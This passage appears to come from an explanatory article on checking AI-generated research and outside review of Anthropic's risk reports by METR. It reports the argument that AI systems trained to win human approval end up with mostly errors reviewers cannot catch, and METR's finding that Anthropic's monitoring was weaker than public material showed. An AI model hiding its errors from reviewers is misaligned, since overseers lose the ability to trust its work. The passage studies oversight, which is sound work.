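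Training can also make review less effective while the work improves. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train agents to win human approval, the remaining errors will be mostly those that people fail to notice. Suppose a body of research contains 100 errors, of which reviewers can catch 70. Training removes 90 percent of those 70 and none of the rest, leaving 7 that reviewers can catch and 30 that they can't. The total has fallen by 63 percent, but the share that reviewers catch has dropped from 70 to 19 percent, and 30 errors still get through, the same number as before.

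For this reason, Carlsmith also wants people to evaluate the process that produces research, by studying how AI systems behave on tasks with checkable answers and how well that behaviour carries over to other tasks. Carlsmith would test and improve these methods through automated empirical research before relying on AI for the conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues see a gap in this approach, because people cannot directly measure whether good performance carries over to tasks they cannot evaluate.

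### Outside review of a company's safety case

Anthropic's risk reports reach conclusions that cannot soon be checked, and METR has reviewed two of the reports. The February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew partly on non-public material, concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version and issued an updated review to cover the changes.

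In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), METR examined the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR therefore might not agree if the claim were made about a more capable model, even if Anthropic kept all its safeguards.

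METR also said it wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, so its agreement is limited evidence that the risk is low. For example, if METR would agree 90 percent of the time when the risk is low and 70 percent of the time when it is high (both figures are invented), its agreement would multiply the odds of low risk by only about 1.3.

METR's criticisms of the argument are worth more than its agreement with the conclusion, because other people can check the criticisms now, without waiting to see what the models do. METR also saw examples left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reviewer could not have discovered that from the published material alone.
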